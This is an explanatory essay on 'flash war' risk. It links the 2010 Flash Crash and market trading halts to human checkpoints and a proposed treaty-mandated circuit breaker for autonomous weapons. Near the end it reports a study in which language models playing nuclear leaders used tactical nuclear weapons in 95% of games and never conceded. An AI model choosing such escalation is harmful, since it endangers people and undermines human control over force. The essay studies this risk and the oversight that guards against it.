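# Circuit breakers against a machine-speed "flash war"

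## The 2010 Flash Crash and the trading halts that followed

A flash war is a hypothetical escalation between automated military systems that happens too fast for people to understand or stop. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, based the idea on the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another drove US share prices sharply down and the prices rebounded within minutes. Regulators then extended the markets' circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt activity when a measured quantity passes a set threshold.

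An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system attacks and nobody is in a position to intervene. A person on the loop is a safeguard only if they can act in time, which is why the speed of the 2010 crash interests people who study weapons.

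### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

News of the European debt crisis had unsettled traders before the crash, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index of leading US shares was down about 2.5%. Standing offers to buy the E-mini, a Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies, had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. These figures come from a joint report by the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). MarketWatch published an edited summary of the report as *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

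At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The program sold all the contracts in 20 minutes. The company had made one other sale of this size in the preceding year, using a mix of manual orders and programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours.

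Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in all, a third of the market's volume. Under the fund company's 9% rule, this higher volume made its program sell faster, even though the market had arguably not yet absorbed what the program had already sold. The E-mini fell about 3% in four minutes. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between linked markets, bought the cheaper futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

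By 2:45 there were too few other buyers, and the high-frequency traders were passing the same contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. Offers to buy fell to $58 million, under 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped a further 1.7% in about 15 seconds. None of this required a malfunction, because each program could help drive the price down while doing what its owner had set it to do.

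It is debatable how much of the crash to blame on the one large order. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, replied to the regulators that the order's 75,000 contracts made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the order was running. These figures do show that the order was a small share of trading, but they don't refute the regulators' explanation, which rests on how the program executed the order in a thin market. Volume was high at 2:45 because the same contracts kept changing hands, and the program could not distinguish this from real demand.

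At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the exchange, called Stop Logic, paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and buyers came back. According to CME Group, the contract reopened at 1056.75, slightly above its last price, and reached 1097 within three minutes. The fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51, so the recovery began while the original seller was still in the market. Prices might have recovered without the pause, but the timing strongly suggests that five seconds was enough to stop the fall.

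Individual shares were hit harder. Many trading firms had built-in pauses that stopped their systems when prices moved too far. Staff then had to work out whether the data were wrong, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market. Orders to trade at the market price were then filled against stub quotes, which are unrealistic prices that dealers post only to meet their obligation to quote. Some shares changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, cancelled all of them after the close. The main indices finished the day about 3% down.

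A single pause that applied to all traders steadied the futures market. In individual shares, many firms' own systems paused their trading separately, which made sense for each firm but helped to remove liquidity from the market.

### How the halts work

The United States already had market-wide circuit breakers in 2010, but none of them tripped. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by the exchanges with advisers from large trading and investment firms, traces the breakers to 19 October 1987, when the Dow fell 22.6% in a day. A year later the exchanges agreed to halt trading whenever the Dow lost 250 points, and again at 400, which at the time meant falls of 12% and 19%. As the index rose, the same point drop became a smaller percentage fall. In October 1997 a 350-point drop stopped the market for the first time, though this was only a 4.54%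 fall, a loss the Dow had reached on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges then switched to percentage thresholds and set them high, at 10%, 20% and 30%.

The Dow fell about 9% in the Flash Crash. Even a slightly deeper fall would not have halted trading, because the rules at the time did not allow a 10% halt after 2:30 p.m.

The present thresholds date from 2012. A computer system compares the S&P 500, recalculated every second, with the previous day's close. A fall of 7% stops trading in all US shares and share options for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% does so again. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither applies at or after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, the official guide for investors, gives the same figures.

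For single shares the SEC first tried something simple. From June 2010 a stock in the S&P 500 stopped trading for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. A more refined system, called limit up-limit down, later replaced this rule, and the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes how it runs. The starting point is a reference price *R*, the average price of trades over the preceding five minutes. Two bands lie around it at

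*R* ± (*R* × *p*),

where *p* is 5% for most large companies' shares and 10% for most others priced above $3. A large company's share with a reference price of $25 can therefore trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell sinks to the lower band, or the highest price anyone bids rises to the upper one, a 15-second clock starts. Should somebody take up that quote or withdraw it in time, trading carries on. Otherwise the share pauses for five minutes.

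The bands improve on a plain halt because they block absurd prices, such as the penny trades of 2010, while still letting people trade at reasonable ones. The pause is for price moves that last.

Overnight trading, when activity is thinnest, will have looser rules. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), issued in August, approved automatic price bands for the hours between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., with a planned start on 6 December 2026. For most shares, the bands sit 20% above and below recent prices. Hitting a band at night does not automatically pause trading. The exchange that lists the share uses human judgment to decide whether to call a halt, which lasts until the overnight session ends.

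### How the halts have performed

The single-share system is triggered often, even on ordinary days, and is hardly noticed. The LULD Plan Operating Committee counted 97,195 occasions in 2025 when a share reached its limit. Roughly eight in nine resolved within 15 seconds, and the other 11.1% led to a pause. That made 10,763 pauses over the year, with a median of 37 a day.

InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* cites the SEC's own study, which counted 1,278 trading halts on 24 August 2015. The trouble centred on exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Safeguards against a sell-off kept nearly half of the underlying shares from trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened. Without live prices for their contents, the funds fell rapidly, and their fall set off the halts. The safeguards that delayed trading in the shares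 had therefore helped to cause the halts.

The market-wide breakers were first triggered under the 2012 rules in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. Trading stopped on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March after the S&P 500 fell 7% each day. On 16 March, the halt came one second after the opening bell. The MWCB Working Group found that trading in more than 9,000 securities stopped promptly each time, that every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and that second-by-second price swings then subsided. It concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm.

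Some caution is warranted because the exchanges were evaluating their own rule and had no comparable days without a halt. The halts also did not stop the declines, as many traders still wanted to sell after the 15-minute pause. On all four days the index fell further once trading resumed, and it closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12% and 5.2%.

### The magnet effect

A publicly known threshold for halting trading can change behaviour before the price reaches it. A trader who wants to sell and expects a halt has a reason to sell immediately, because after the halt it may be too late. That sale pushes the price closer to the threshold and gives the next trader the same reason to sell. This is called the magnet effect. If it is strong enough, a circuit breaker causes the panic it was meant to prevent.

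The best-known example is China, which introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016 and withdrew it within days. Later that year, a subcommittee advising the SEC cited evidence that selling in China had intensified as prices neared the 7% mark because traders hurried to finish before the breaker closed the market. The subcommittee wanted the first American threshold raised from 7% back to 10%.

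After March 2020 the MWCB Working Group reached the opposite conclusion, finding no sign that the 7% or 13% threshold had pulled the index toward it. On 11 March the index fell 6.07% and then rebounded before reaching the first threshold. On 16 March it fell as far as 12.18% below the previous close but did not reach the second. The one member who had also served on the earlier subcommittee agreed with the group's finding.

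This evidence is weaker than it sounds. A magnet effect would appear as a rush of selling as prices neared the threshold, but on three of the four days there was little time to observe one, because the halt came within six minutes of the opening, after heavy overnight falls. Price movements after the halt are also little evidence of why people were selling before it.

A halt's effect on traders probably matters more than the exact percentage that triggers it. In China, a 7% move ended trading for the day. The American breaker of October 1997 also closed the market for the day at its second threshold, which the market reached 24 minutes after reopening from the first halt. Observers at the time thought that the nearness of the second threshold, and the prospect of being unable to exit positions until the next day, may have added to the selling. A 15-minute pause is much less of a threat. The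 only American threshold that still closes the market for the day is 20%. The MWCB Working Group declined to draw a conclusion about that threshold because the index has never come near it under the present rules.

### What makes a market halt possible

Trading halts depend on someone being able to stop all traders. *Preventing a flash war*, a Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law paper by Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton, treats central control as the essential feature of a circuit breaker. It contrasts an exchange, which can halt trading without the traders' consent, with a battlefield, where no one has that authority. Even in finance, central control is imperfect. In March 2020, CME did not receive the automatic halt signal sent to the stock exchanges. Its staff listened in on a conference call and halted their own market by hand, about a minute late each time, and some 4,400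 contracts traded during those delays.

The parties also need a measure they all accept. Price works unusually well because it is a single public number that a computer can check every second. Choosing the threshold was harder, and the exchanges changed it three times between 1988 and 2012 despite having decades of daily records.

Participation in a halt also has to be compulsory. A firm that stops trading alone loses business to its rivals and cannot be sure that they will stop too. If the halt binds every firm, none can gain by continuing to trade. On 6 May 2010, firms paused individually to protect themselves, and buyers left the market at the same time.

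A halt that comes slightly late does limited harm in a market, because exchanges can cancel trades and return the shares and money to their previous owners. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the Flash Crash, and in March 2020 the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 that had gone through after the halts began. However, traders told regulators in 2010 that not knowing which trades would stand had made them less willing to trade. That September, the SEC approved more objective rules for deciding which trades to cancel.

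## Scharre's argument for human checkpoints

Scharre thinks automated forces could escalate against each other much as trading programs did in the 2010 flash crash. His remedy is to keep people in a position to stop their own weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) pointed out that war, unlike a market where trading can be halted, has "no arbiter to call 'time out'", so militaries would need fail-safes of their own. He drew the same contrast in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), and his book *Army of None* (2018) gives the full argument.

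The 2016 report also compares the human operator of a weapon to a circuit breaker. Scharre meant a person who approves each attack separately, so that one mistaken shot doesn't lead straight to the next. The comparison can cause confusion because a market circuit breaker automatically halts trading for everyone, while the operator is a checkpoint inside one side's weapon system and has no power over the enemy's.

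### How an exchange runs away

Chapter 13 of *Army of None*, which introduces the flash war, includes a much simpler example than the Flash Crash. Two Amazon booksellers used programs to price the same genetics book. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, to be slightly cheaper. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Michael Eisen, the biologist who noticed this, guessed that bordeebook didn't own a copy and wanted to cover the cost of buying one if someone ordered it.

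Each daily round multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268,

a rise of about 27%. The price reached $23,698,655.93 before someone at one of the companies apparently noticed, and it then settled at $134.97. From a starting price of about $135, the climb would have taken 51 days.

A simple limit would have stopped the price spiral early. After one, two and three days the price is 1.27, 1.61 and 2.04 times its starting level, so a rule that halts repricing at double the starting price takes effect on the third day, at about $275. Either seller could have adopted this rule alone, because once one price stops moving, so does the other. A cautious bookseller risks at most a lost sale, but an army that stops firing while its enemy continues could lose far more, so a one-sided limit is much harder to accept in war.

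Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University, described a military version to Scharre. She worried less about a single robot than about networks of robots. In her scenario, rivals such as India and Pakistan patrol their border with autonomous systems. Each side links its systems to others and permits them to escalate in self-defence. An encounter between two patrols then spreads very quickly.

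The links between the robots make this scenario dangerous. A single robot that returns one shot for each shot it receives continues the exchange without enlarging it, but if ten linked robots each fire one shot back when any of them is shot at, the response is ten times the provocation. The other side's network may then multiply it again. This could happen even if every robot followed its self-defence rule correctly.

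### What a person adds

Scharre assesses a weapon by its damage potential, the harm it could do between when it starts to fail and when a person can correct it. This depends on the weapon's firepower, range and speed, and on how long correction takes.

He compares two weapons that home in on enemy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and its crew must launch it at a known or likely target. The Israeli Harpy can circle for more than two and a half hours, searching a wide area and choosing a radar by itself. If the same fault made both weapons mistake friendly radars for hostile ones, the Harpy would be much more likely to find one to attack. An autonomous drone with several missiles could repeat the error until it had fired them all. Other drones with the same software would probably share the fault, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make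 exactly the same mistake at once.

Scharre takes his explanation of why such failures spread from Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are tightly coupled, meaning that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. Requiring a person's approval between attacks loosens the coupling.

Chapter 19 of *Army of None* separates three roles that people play in an attack. As an essential operator, a person performs a task the weapon needs in order to work, such as guiding it. As a moral agent, they judge whether the attack is right. As a fail-safe, they step in if the machine fails or circumstances change.

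An American F-15E crew played all three roles over Kosovo in 1999 while guiding a weapon by its camera toward the reported position of a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The operator's role is the easiest to automate, since a satellite-guided bomb can steer itself to a target, but Scharre wants people to keep the other two roles.

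His model is C-RAM, a system that protects US bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Its radars detect and track incoming fire, and its software marks zones around friendly aircraft where the system must not shoot. An operator then checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and presses a button to authorise firing. The software tracks aircraft more precisely than a person could, and the operator may notice something the system's designers didn't foresee.

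### When the person trusts the machine

A human checkpoint is only useful if the person there exercises judgment. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Scharre notes that people were in the loop both times. The Patriot system mistook the Tornado for an anti-radar missile, and the electronic check for friendly aircraft also failed. *Army of None* blames the shootings on "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation".

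Scharre nevertheless thinks the operators prevented something worse by regaining control and stopping the system. He argues that a Patriot could have shot down many more friendly aircraft if nobody had been able to halt it. This is plausible, since batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, but nobody can check what a fully autonomous Patriot would have done. The shootings do show that human approval offers little protection when operators accept whatever the machine proposes. Scharre proposes better training, clearer displays and a culture in which operators feel responsible for each shot.

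The opposite case is that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983, when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov thought a real first strike would involve far more than five, and he knew the system was new, so he reported a malfunction. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. An automated system, Scharre writes, would have done whatever it was programmed to do. Petrov may have prevented a nuclear war, but nobody knows how his superiors would have treated a report of a real attack.

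Chapter 18 of *Army of None* gives another Cold War example that bears more directly on automatic rules. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers agreed in advance to attack if anyone shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba. A machine given that instruction would have attacked when a missile brought one down, but the advisers changed their minds. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, later explained that they had realised the shootdown might have been an accident.

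David Danks, a philosopher and psychologist whom Scharre consulted, said that people are bad at predicting what they will want in situations they have never faced. This is a good reason not to automate an attack but a weaker reason not to automate a pause, because commanders can usually resume an attack they stopped by mistake but cannot take back one launched by mistake.

Scharre uses these cases to argue for crisis stability, a condition in which a crisis becomes a war only if a country's leaders choose war. But human judgment can also endanger that stability, and a single human checkpoint might well have failed on 27 October 1962. That day, US ships dropped signalling depth charges on the Soviet submarine B-59, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to sailors on board, the captain ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo for launch. The launch needed the consent of Vasili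 Arkhipov, a more senior officer who happened to be on the submarine, and he refused.

### Where the checkpoint breaks down

Scharre admits that human checkpoints stop working when events outrun human reactions or when the enemy cuts communications.

Scharre illustrates the problem of speed with chess. In 2018 he wrote that a person and a computer together generally played better than either alone, but that with only 30 to 60 seconds for each move, the person added nothing and could introduce errors. He expected that computers would eventually play better without human help, however much time was available.

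At least 30 countries already have defensive systems, including missile defences, that can operate with a person supervising them ("on the loop") rather than approving each engagement ("in the loop"). Scharre considers the risk of this arrangement manageable because these systems protect crewed ships, vehicles and bases, where people can physically disable them. A distant swarm of drones would lack that backup. Even a supervisor with a working stop button may have little control, which Scharre compares to giving an inattentive passenger the steering wheel of a self-driving car at highway speed.

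Communications are less of a barrier than they seem, because a person needs very little data to approve a target. Chapter 19 describes a plan by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for a drone link that carries 50 kilobits a second. A grainy 12-kilobyte (96-kilobit) targeting image would take about two seconds to send, and a trained operator could use it to tell a tank from a bus.

If the link fails completely, the weapon has to follow instructions that its commanders chose beforehand. Scharre describes three possible settings:

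| Setting | What the weapon may do without a link |
|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Attack only targets that people have already approved, and defend itself only by non-lethal means |
| Fail-dangerous | Attack only approved targets, but use limited lethal force to defend itself |
| Fail-deadly | Find and attack new targets, and use lethal force to defend itself |

He thinks the middle setting may sometimes be justified, because militaries are unlikely to send expensive drones into danger without any defence.

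Weapons that can fight without a communications link may make a crisis more stable in one respect, since an enemy gains less from a surprise attack on communications. But without a link, commanders can't call the weapons back. Scharre compares this to the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought because they hadn't heard that their governments had signed a peace treaty.

### The "shoot second" rule

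Scharre proposes a "shoot second" rule for robots that meet when no person is in contact with them. They would hold fire unless fired upon. He adds in chapter 21 that any return fire should be limited, discriminating and proportionate.

Requiring return fire to be proportionate matters as much as requiring it to come second. Roff's border patrols could all hold fire until attacked and still escalate, because each side's response could be larger than the attack that provoked it. In the Amazon example, the price rose because the product of the two sellers' multipliers was more than one. If bordeebook had matched its rival's price, the product would have been 0.9983 and the price would have drifted slowly down. Return fire that never exceeds the original attack similarly dampens escalation, provided that the limit covers the whole network's combined response and the machines judge the attack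 correctly. They may well misjudge it, and Scharre also warns that someone could provoke a robot into firing and then hide behind civilians.

He offers the rule as part of a voluntary code of conduct, one of four options in chapter 21. He judges the options by whether they draw a clear line, whether states would give up something of real military value, and whether each state could tell if others were complying.

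A ban on all fully autonomous weapons does badly on these tests. Such weapons would be useful where the enemy jams communications, and a software change could turn a drone that needs human approval into one that doesn't. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people has better prospects. People move slowly enough for an operator to approve each attack, so militaries would give up less. The moral case is also strong, since a soldier can climb out of a tank that a machine is targeting but "can't stop being human". Scharre's remaining option is a general principle that people must exercise judgment over the use of force, which could guide decisions about weapons not yet invented.

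Of the four, the code of conduct deals most directly with a flash war. Scharre thinks states would follow it out of self-interest during a crisis, when neither side wants its robots to start a war. He expects it to collapse once a full war begins.

### How fast a war could move

Bradford Tousley, who directed DARPA's Tactical Technology Office, told Scharre that automated trading was a "great analogy" for the problems of military automation, and agreed that "there's no 'time out' in the military". But he wasn't worried about a flash war, because weapons take time to reach their targets. Even a hypersonic weapon takes about 20 minutes to travel 700 miles, whereas trading programs act in a fraction of a second. He made an exception for cyberspace and electronic warfare, the contest over radio and radar signals, where harm can happen in milliseconds.

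This is a strong objection to the idea that a conventional war could be over before anyone notices, but it is weaker when the two sides are close together. Tousley's hypersonic weapon covers 35 miles in a minute, and opposing patrols on a border or at sea may be much closer than that. A long flight also doesn't help if nobody can recall the weapon. Petrov had barely enough time to decide, and he had minutes.

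Scharre largely accepts the physical point. In an interview recorded in October 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, he estimated that a large missile exchange might last several hours, perhaps ten, and that even a very fast ground invasion would take days. He also said that history has no real examples of accidental wars, though it has many of miscalculation. He worries that thousands of drones and missiles could act at once, too many for people to direct, even if none moves unusually fast.

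Scharre put war on that scale perhaps 30 or 40 years away. He expected only isolated uses of autonomous weapons over the next five to ten years, with small swarms following in 15 to 20 years. Cyber conflict would reach machine speed much sooner, because software can act there without moving anything physical. These dates are guesses that depend mainly on how slowly armed forces change their habits. In the same interview, Scharre said that AI had advanced faster than he expected, and that some things he had predicted for around 2040 were already happening. A major war could also speed up adoption, since he believes militaries ultimately use what works on the battlefield.

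In the interview, Scharre considered a complete ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic but favoured exploring a ban on those that target people. He wanted all nuclear powers to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. He also suggested better testing and an "autonomous incidents agreement", under which states would set rules for how their machines behave near one another in peacetime.

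Scharre said he liked one idea borrowed directly from the stock market, "human circuit breakers" in AI systems, including autonomous weapons and cyberweapons. These would limit how far a system could go before a person had to act for it to continue. That would solve part of the speed problem, because a slow human reaction would only leave the weapon idle, whereas it can be disastrous with a supervised weapon that keeps firing until someone stops it. Idleness could also be dangerous in the middle of a battle, though, and the limit would bind only the military that installed it.

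Scharre did not present this as a way to halt a war between two sides. Earlier in the interview, when asked about machine-speed conflict, he said of the market's circuit breakers, "There's no good way to do that in warfare." He found the idea of a speed limit on war appealing but said he didn't know how anyone could impose one.

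## A design for an automatic battlefield halt

Scharre saw no good way to call a timeout in war. Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton sketch one in a paper from the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. Brown is an American infantry commander, Gould is a doctoral student in mathematics and former investment analyst, and Hamilton is an Oxford lecturer who has been a bond trader and an artilleryman. The paper is undated, but it discusses an executive order on AI that President Trump issued in 2025, so it was written that year or later.

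They doubt that human approval is enough. A commander whose software reports Chinese paratroopers heading for Taiwan has minutes to respond and no time to verify the report, and will probably do what the software recommends. Software designed to maximise the chance of winning may well recommend escalation, just as selling is the sensible move for each trader in a falling market. If both sides' software recommends escalation, requiring human approval may only delay it.

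### How the halt would work

The halt depends on an escalation metric, a number meant to measure how fast a conflict is growing. Brown, Gould and Hamilton suggest basing it on the increase in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If the conflict escalates too fast, a circuit breaker trips in every autonomous weapon and AI decision aid on all sides, and offensive action pauses or scales back. Surveillance and intelligence systems keep running so commanders can see what is happening.

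A treaty would require states to build the breaker into all their military AI. The proposal cites as a precedent the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the ban on chemical arms. It also calls for the Pentagon's AI office to simulate escalation and test possible breakers.

The design is still an outline. It doesn't specify a formula, a threshold, how long the pause would last or who would end it. Someone would have to decide how many extra soldiers count as much as one new front, and over what area and period to count them.

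The suggested ingredients may also be too slow. Two robot patrols could escalate from one shot to hundreds without opening a new front or using a new type of weapon. A count of shots, or of attacks on computer networks, would detect this sooner.

Another difficulty is that the pause exempts systems that find targets, so each side could spend the pause choosing what to hit when it ends.

### A worked exchange of fire

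The numbers in this example are invented. Two robot patrols meet and one fires a single shot. Every 10 seconds, the side that was just fired on replies with 1.5 times as many shots as it received, so the *n*th reply contains 1.5*ⁿ* shots. A circuit breaker trips when a reply reaches 20 shots.

| Reply | Shots in that reply | Time elapsed, at 10 seconds per reply | Time elapsed, at 20 minutes per reply |
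|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 5 | 40 seconds | 80 minutes |
| 7th | 17 | 70 seconds | 140 minutes |
| 8th | 26 | 80 seconds | 160 minutes |
| 18th | about 1,480 | 3 minutes | 6 hours |

The breaker trips at the eighth reply, after 80 seconds, when the two sides have fired about 75 shots between them. If a supervisor needs three minutes to understand the situation and intervene, the exchange reaches its eighteenth reply and about 4,430 shots, assuming ammunition lasts. Real patrols would probably run out long before that, but linked units could join in, and a cyberattack uses no ammunition.

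The exact threshold makes surprisingly little difference when growth is this fast. Doubling it to 40 shots delays the halt by only 20 seconds.

If replies are 20 minutes apart, roughly the flight time in Tousley's hypersonic example, the supervisor can step in before the first reply. An automatic halt would therefore help most in cyber operations, electronic warfare and encounters at close range. For long-range missiles, alerting leaders when the metric climbs would provide most of the benefit and leave the decision to them.

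A fast exchange could still lead to a slower, more dangerous one. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, warned that autonomous cyber tools might stray into sensitive parts of an opponent's strategic military networks during a crisis. Halting the cyber exchange within seconds might keep a government from mistaking it for preparation for a nuclear strike.

### What war games show about the danger

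The example assumes that each side responds with more force than it received. There is some evidence from war games on whether people and machines do this, although none of the three sets of games below tested an automatic halt.

RAND, an American research organisation, reported on one such game in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In its scenario, China dominates East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance it, and all sides have autonomous systems. Yuna Huh Wong, the report's lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether machine-speed decisions could cause equally fast escalation.

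The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, published a move-by-move account in December 2020. Following its AI's instructions, China blockaded one Japanese port with one destroyer. The blockade baffled the Americans and failed. China then began a submarine campaign and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent out submarine hunters, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. In response, the allies sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China launched a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, and they withdrew.

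RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in a single exploratory game. The account of the game supports another explanation at least as well, that players saw little risk in attacking uncrewed targets and misjudged what the other side would tolerate. There was no slower version for comparison, so the game could not isolate the effect of speed.

Wong recalled that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature", but none of the three components that Brown, Gould and Hamilton suggest for their metric measures deaths.

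The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a more controlled experiment in early 2023, which Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias describe in *Algorithmic Stability*. Across two games, 29 players with at least ten years of national security experience each chose how one nuclear power would respond in a crisis with another. The organisers had scripted the rival's moves, which escalated over three rounds from a political crisis to limited strikes and then to attacks across the region. They randomly divided the players into a group that knew the extent of the rival's military AI and a group that knew only that the rival had some.

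The groups' overall strategies in the first round did not differ significantly, and more than 60% of players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and military moves. Their estimates of nuclear risk did not differ significantly either. In the third round, however, the players who didn't know the extent of the rival's AI chose stronger conventional strikes.

The authors read the results as evidence against the view that AI inherently escalates conflicts. They don't rule out flash wars, but they doubt that software would readily mistake a crisis for war, since wars are rare in the data it learns from. They also think no senior leader would hand every decision to an algorithm.

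That is a lot to conclude from this experiment. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the experiment compared players who knew the extent of that AI with players who did not. With 29 players, finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists. The paper acknowledges that the sample was small and suggests adding a rival with no AI. The games also tested only the choices people made from a menu of options, not speed, and a flash war could start among weapons before any leader had a choice to make.

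In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne replaced the human players with language models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and chose their actions at the same time. They had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

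At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side made a nuclear-level move, such as a threat or a strike, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Deadlines changed the models' behaviour. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games, and its opponents learned they could safely escalate against it. It lost all four of those games against other models. In games with a deadline it became far more aggressive and won six of eight. Two deadline games ended with nuclear strikes on the final turn.

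Payne measured these deadlines in turns, and the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning. He therefore tested choices under a deadline rather than machine-speed interaction. He also notes that each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so he could not fully separate its effect from that of the scenario's other details.

Payne's results suggest that players who never concede anything might still stop if a rule stopped both sides. But they also suggest a danger in freezing the fighting at a known point, because that point acts as a deadline. A losing side might strike hard just before it, in a military version of the magnet effect.

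### Objections and replies

A battlefield has no central authority to order a halt, so Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose installing the breaker in every weapon in advance, where it would work without an order.

But a battlefield has no public number like a share price, so each side would have to calculate the metric from its own sensors while the enemy tried to hide its forces. In the worked example, a side that failed to detect a quarter of the shots would count only 19 at the eighth reply and keep fighting. A shared signal could let either side's breaker stop both sides, provided the signal got through and the other side honoured it.

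If only one side stops, it may invite an attack. Burgess Laird's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (RAND, 2020) raised this problem. People might recognise a drop in enemy activity as an offer to talk, but weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might respond by advancing.

The surveillance that stays on during the pause could quickly show whether the enemy had stopped too, and the breaker could release the weapons if the enemy hadn't. This check would have to last longer than the flight time of shots already in the air, or each side would mistake the other's earlier shots for a violation. An enemy that cheated would still be able to fire briefly without a response.

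An aggressor could also stay just below the threshold. In the example, replies of 19 shots every 10 seconds would never trip the breaker, yet would add up to 6,840 shots in an hour. A limit on the running total would catch this, but it would also trip in any long war.

Brown, Gould and Hamilton foresee this objection and suggest a metric that detects subtler aggression, along with rules that let defenders respond proportionately. They add that even if defenders suffer short-term tactical defeats, the halt will have kept a skirmish from becoming a wider war. This last argument is weak when the aggressor wants territory. If troops have just landed on an island, a pause gives them time to dig in, and the defender may never retake the island. Few governments would sign a treaty that carried that risk.

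False alarms would be a problem even if nobody cheated. A market can tolerate frequent pauses, but an army that stopped attacking because of a false alarm might lose the battle.

An enemy could also trip the breaker deliberately. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, describe how adversaries can corrupt the data that train a military AI system or feed it false inputs once it is deployed. An attacker might use a swarm of cheap decoys to raise the apparent number of combatants enough to freeze the defender's autonomous weapons, then attack with crewed forces, which the breaker would not stop. Horowitz and colleagues worry that a third country could hack one side's weapon to widen a war between its rivals. Such a country could also trip a breaker to help the side it preferred.

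Requiring several independent sensors to agree would make both kinds of false trip rarer, but it would also delay the halt. Letting commanders override the halt would limit the damage from a false trip, but would make it easy for both sides to avoid a genuine one.

Jamming could stop a halt signal from reaching the weapons. A weapon could instead carry its own breaker that counts what its sensors detect, but a single drone's sensors can't show whether fighting has spread to another front. Militaries also wouldn't want weapons that stop whenever they lose contact, because the ability to fight through jamming is, as Laird points out, one of the main attractions of autonomy.

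The instructions a weapon follows automatically when it loses its communications link can also fail. Horowitz and colleagues cite the American RQ-170 stealth drone that came down in Iran in 2011 as an example of the limits of such measures. They add that cutting a weapon's links would close some routes for hackers but make the weapon impossible to recall. Scharre's "human circuit breakers" would not depend on a link, since a weapon that has used up its allowance of shots needs no signal to stop. But the allowance would limit only that weapon's fire, without measuring the wider conflict.

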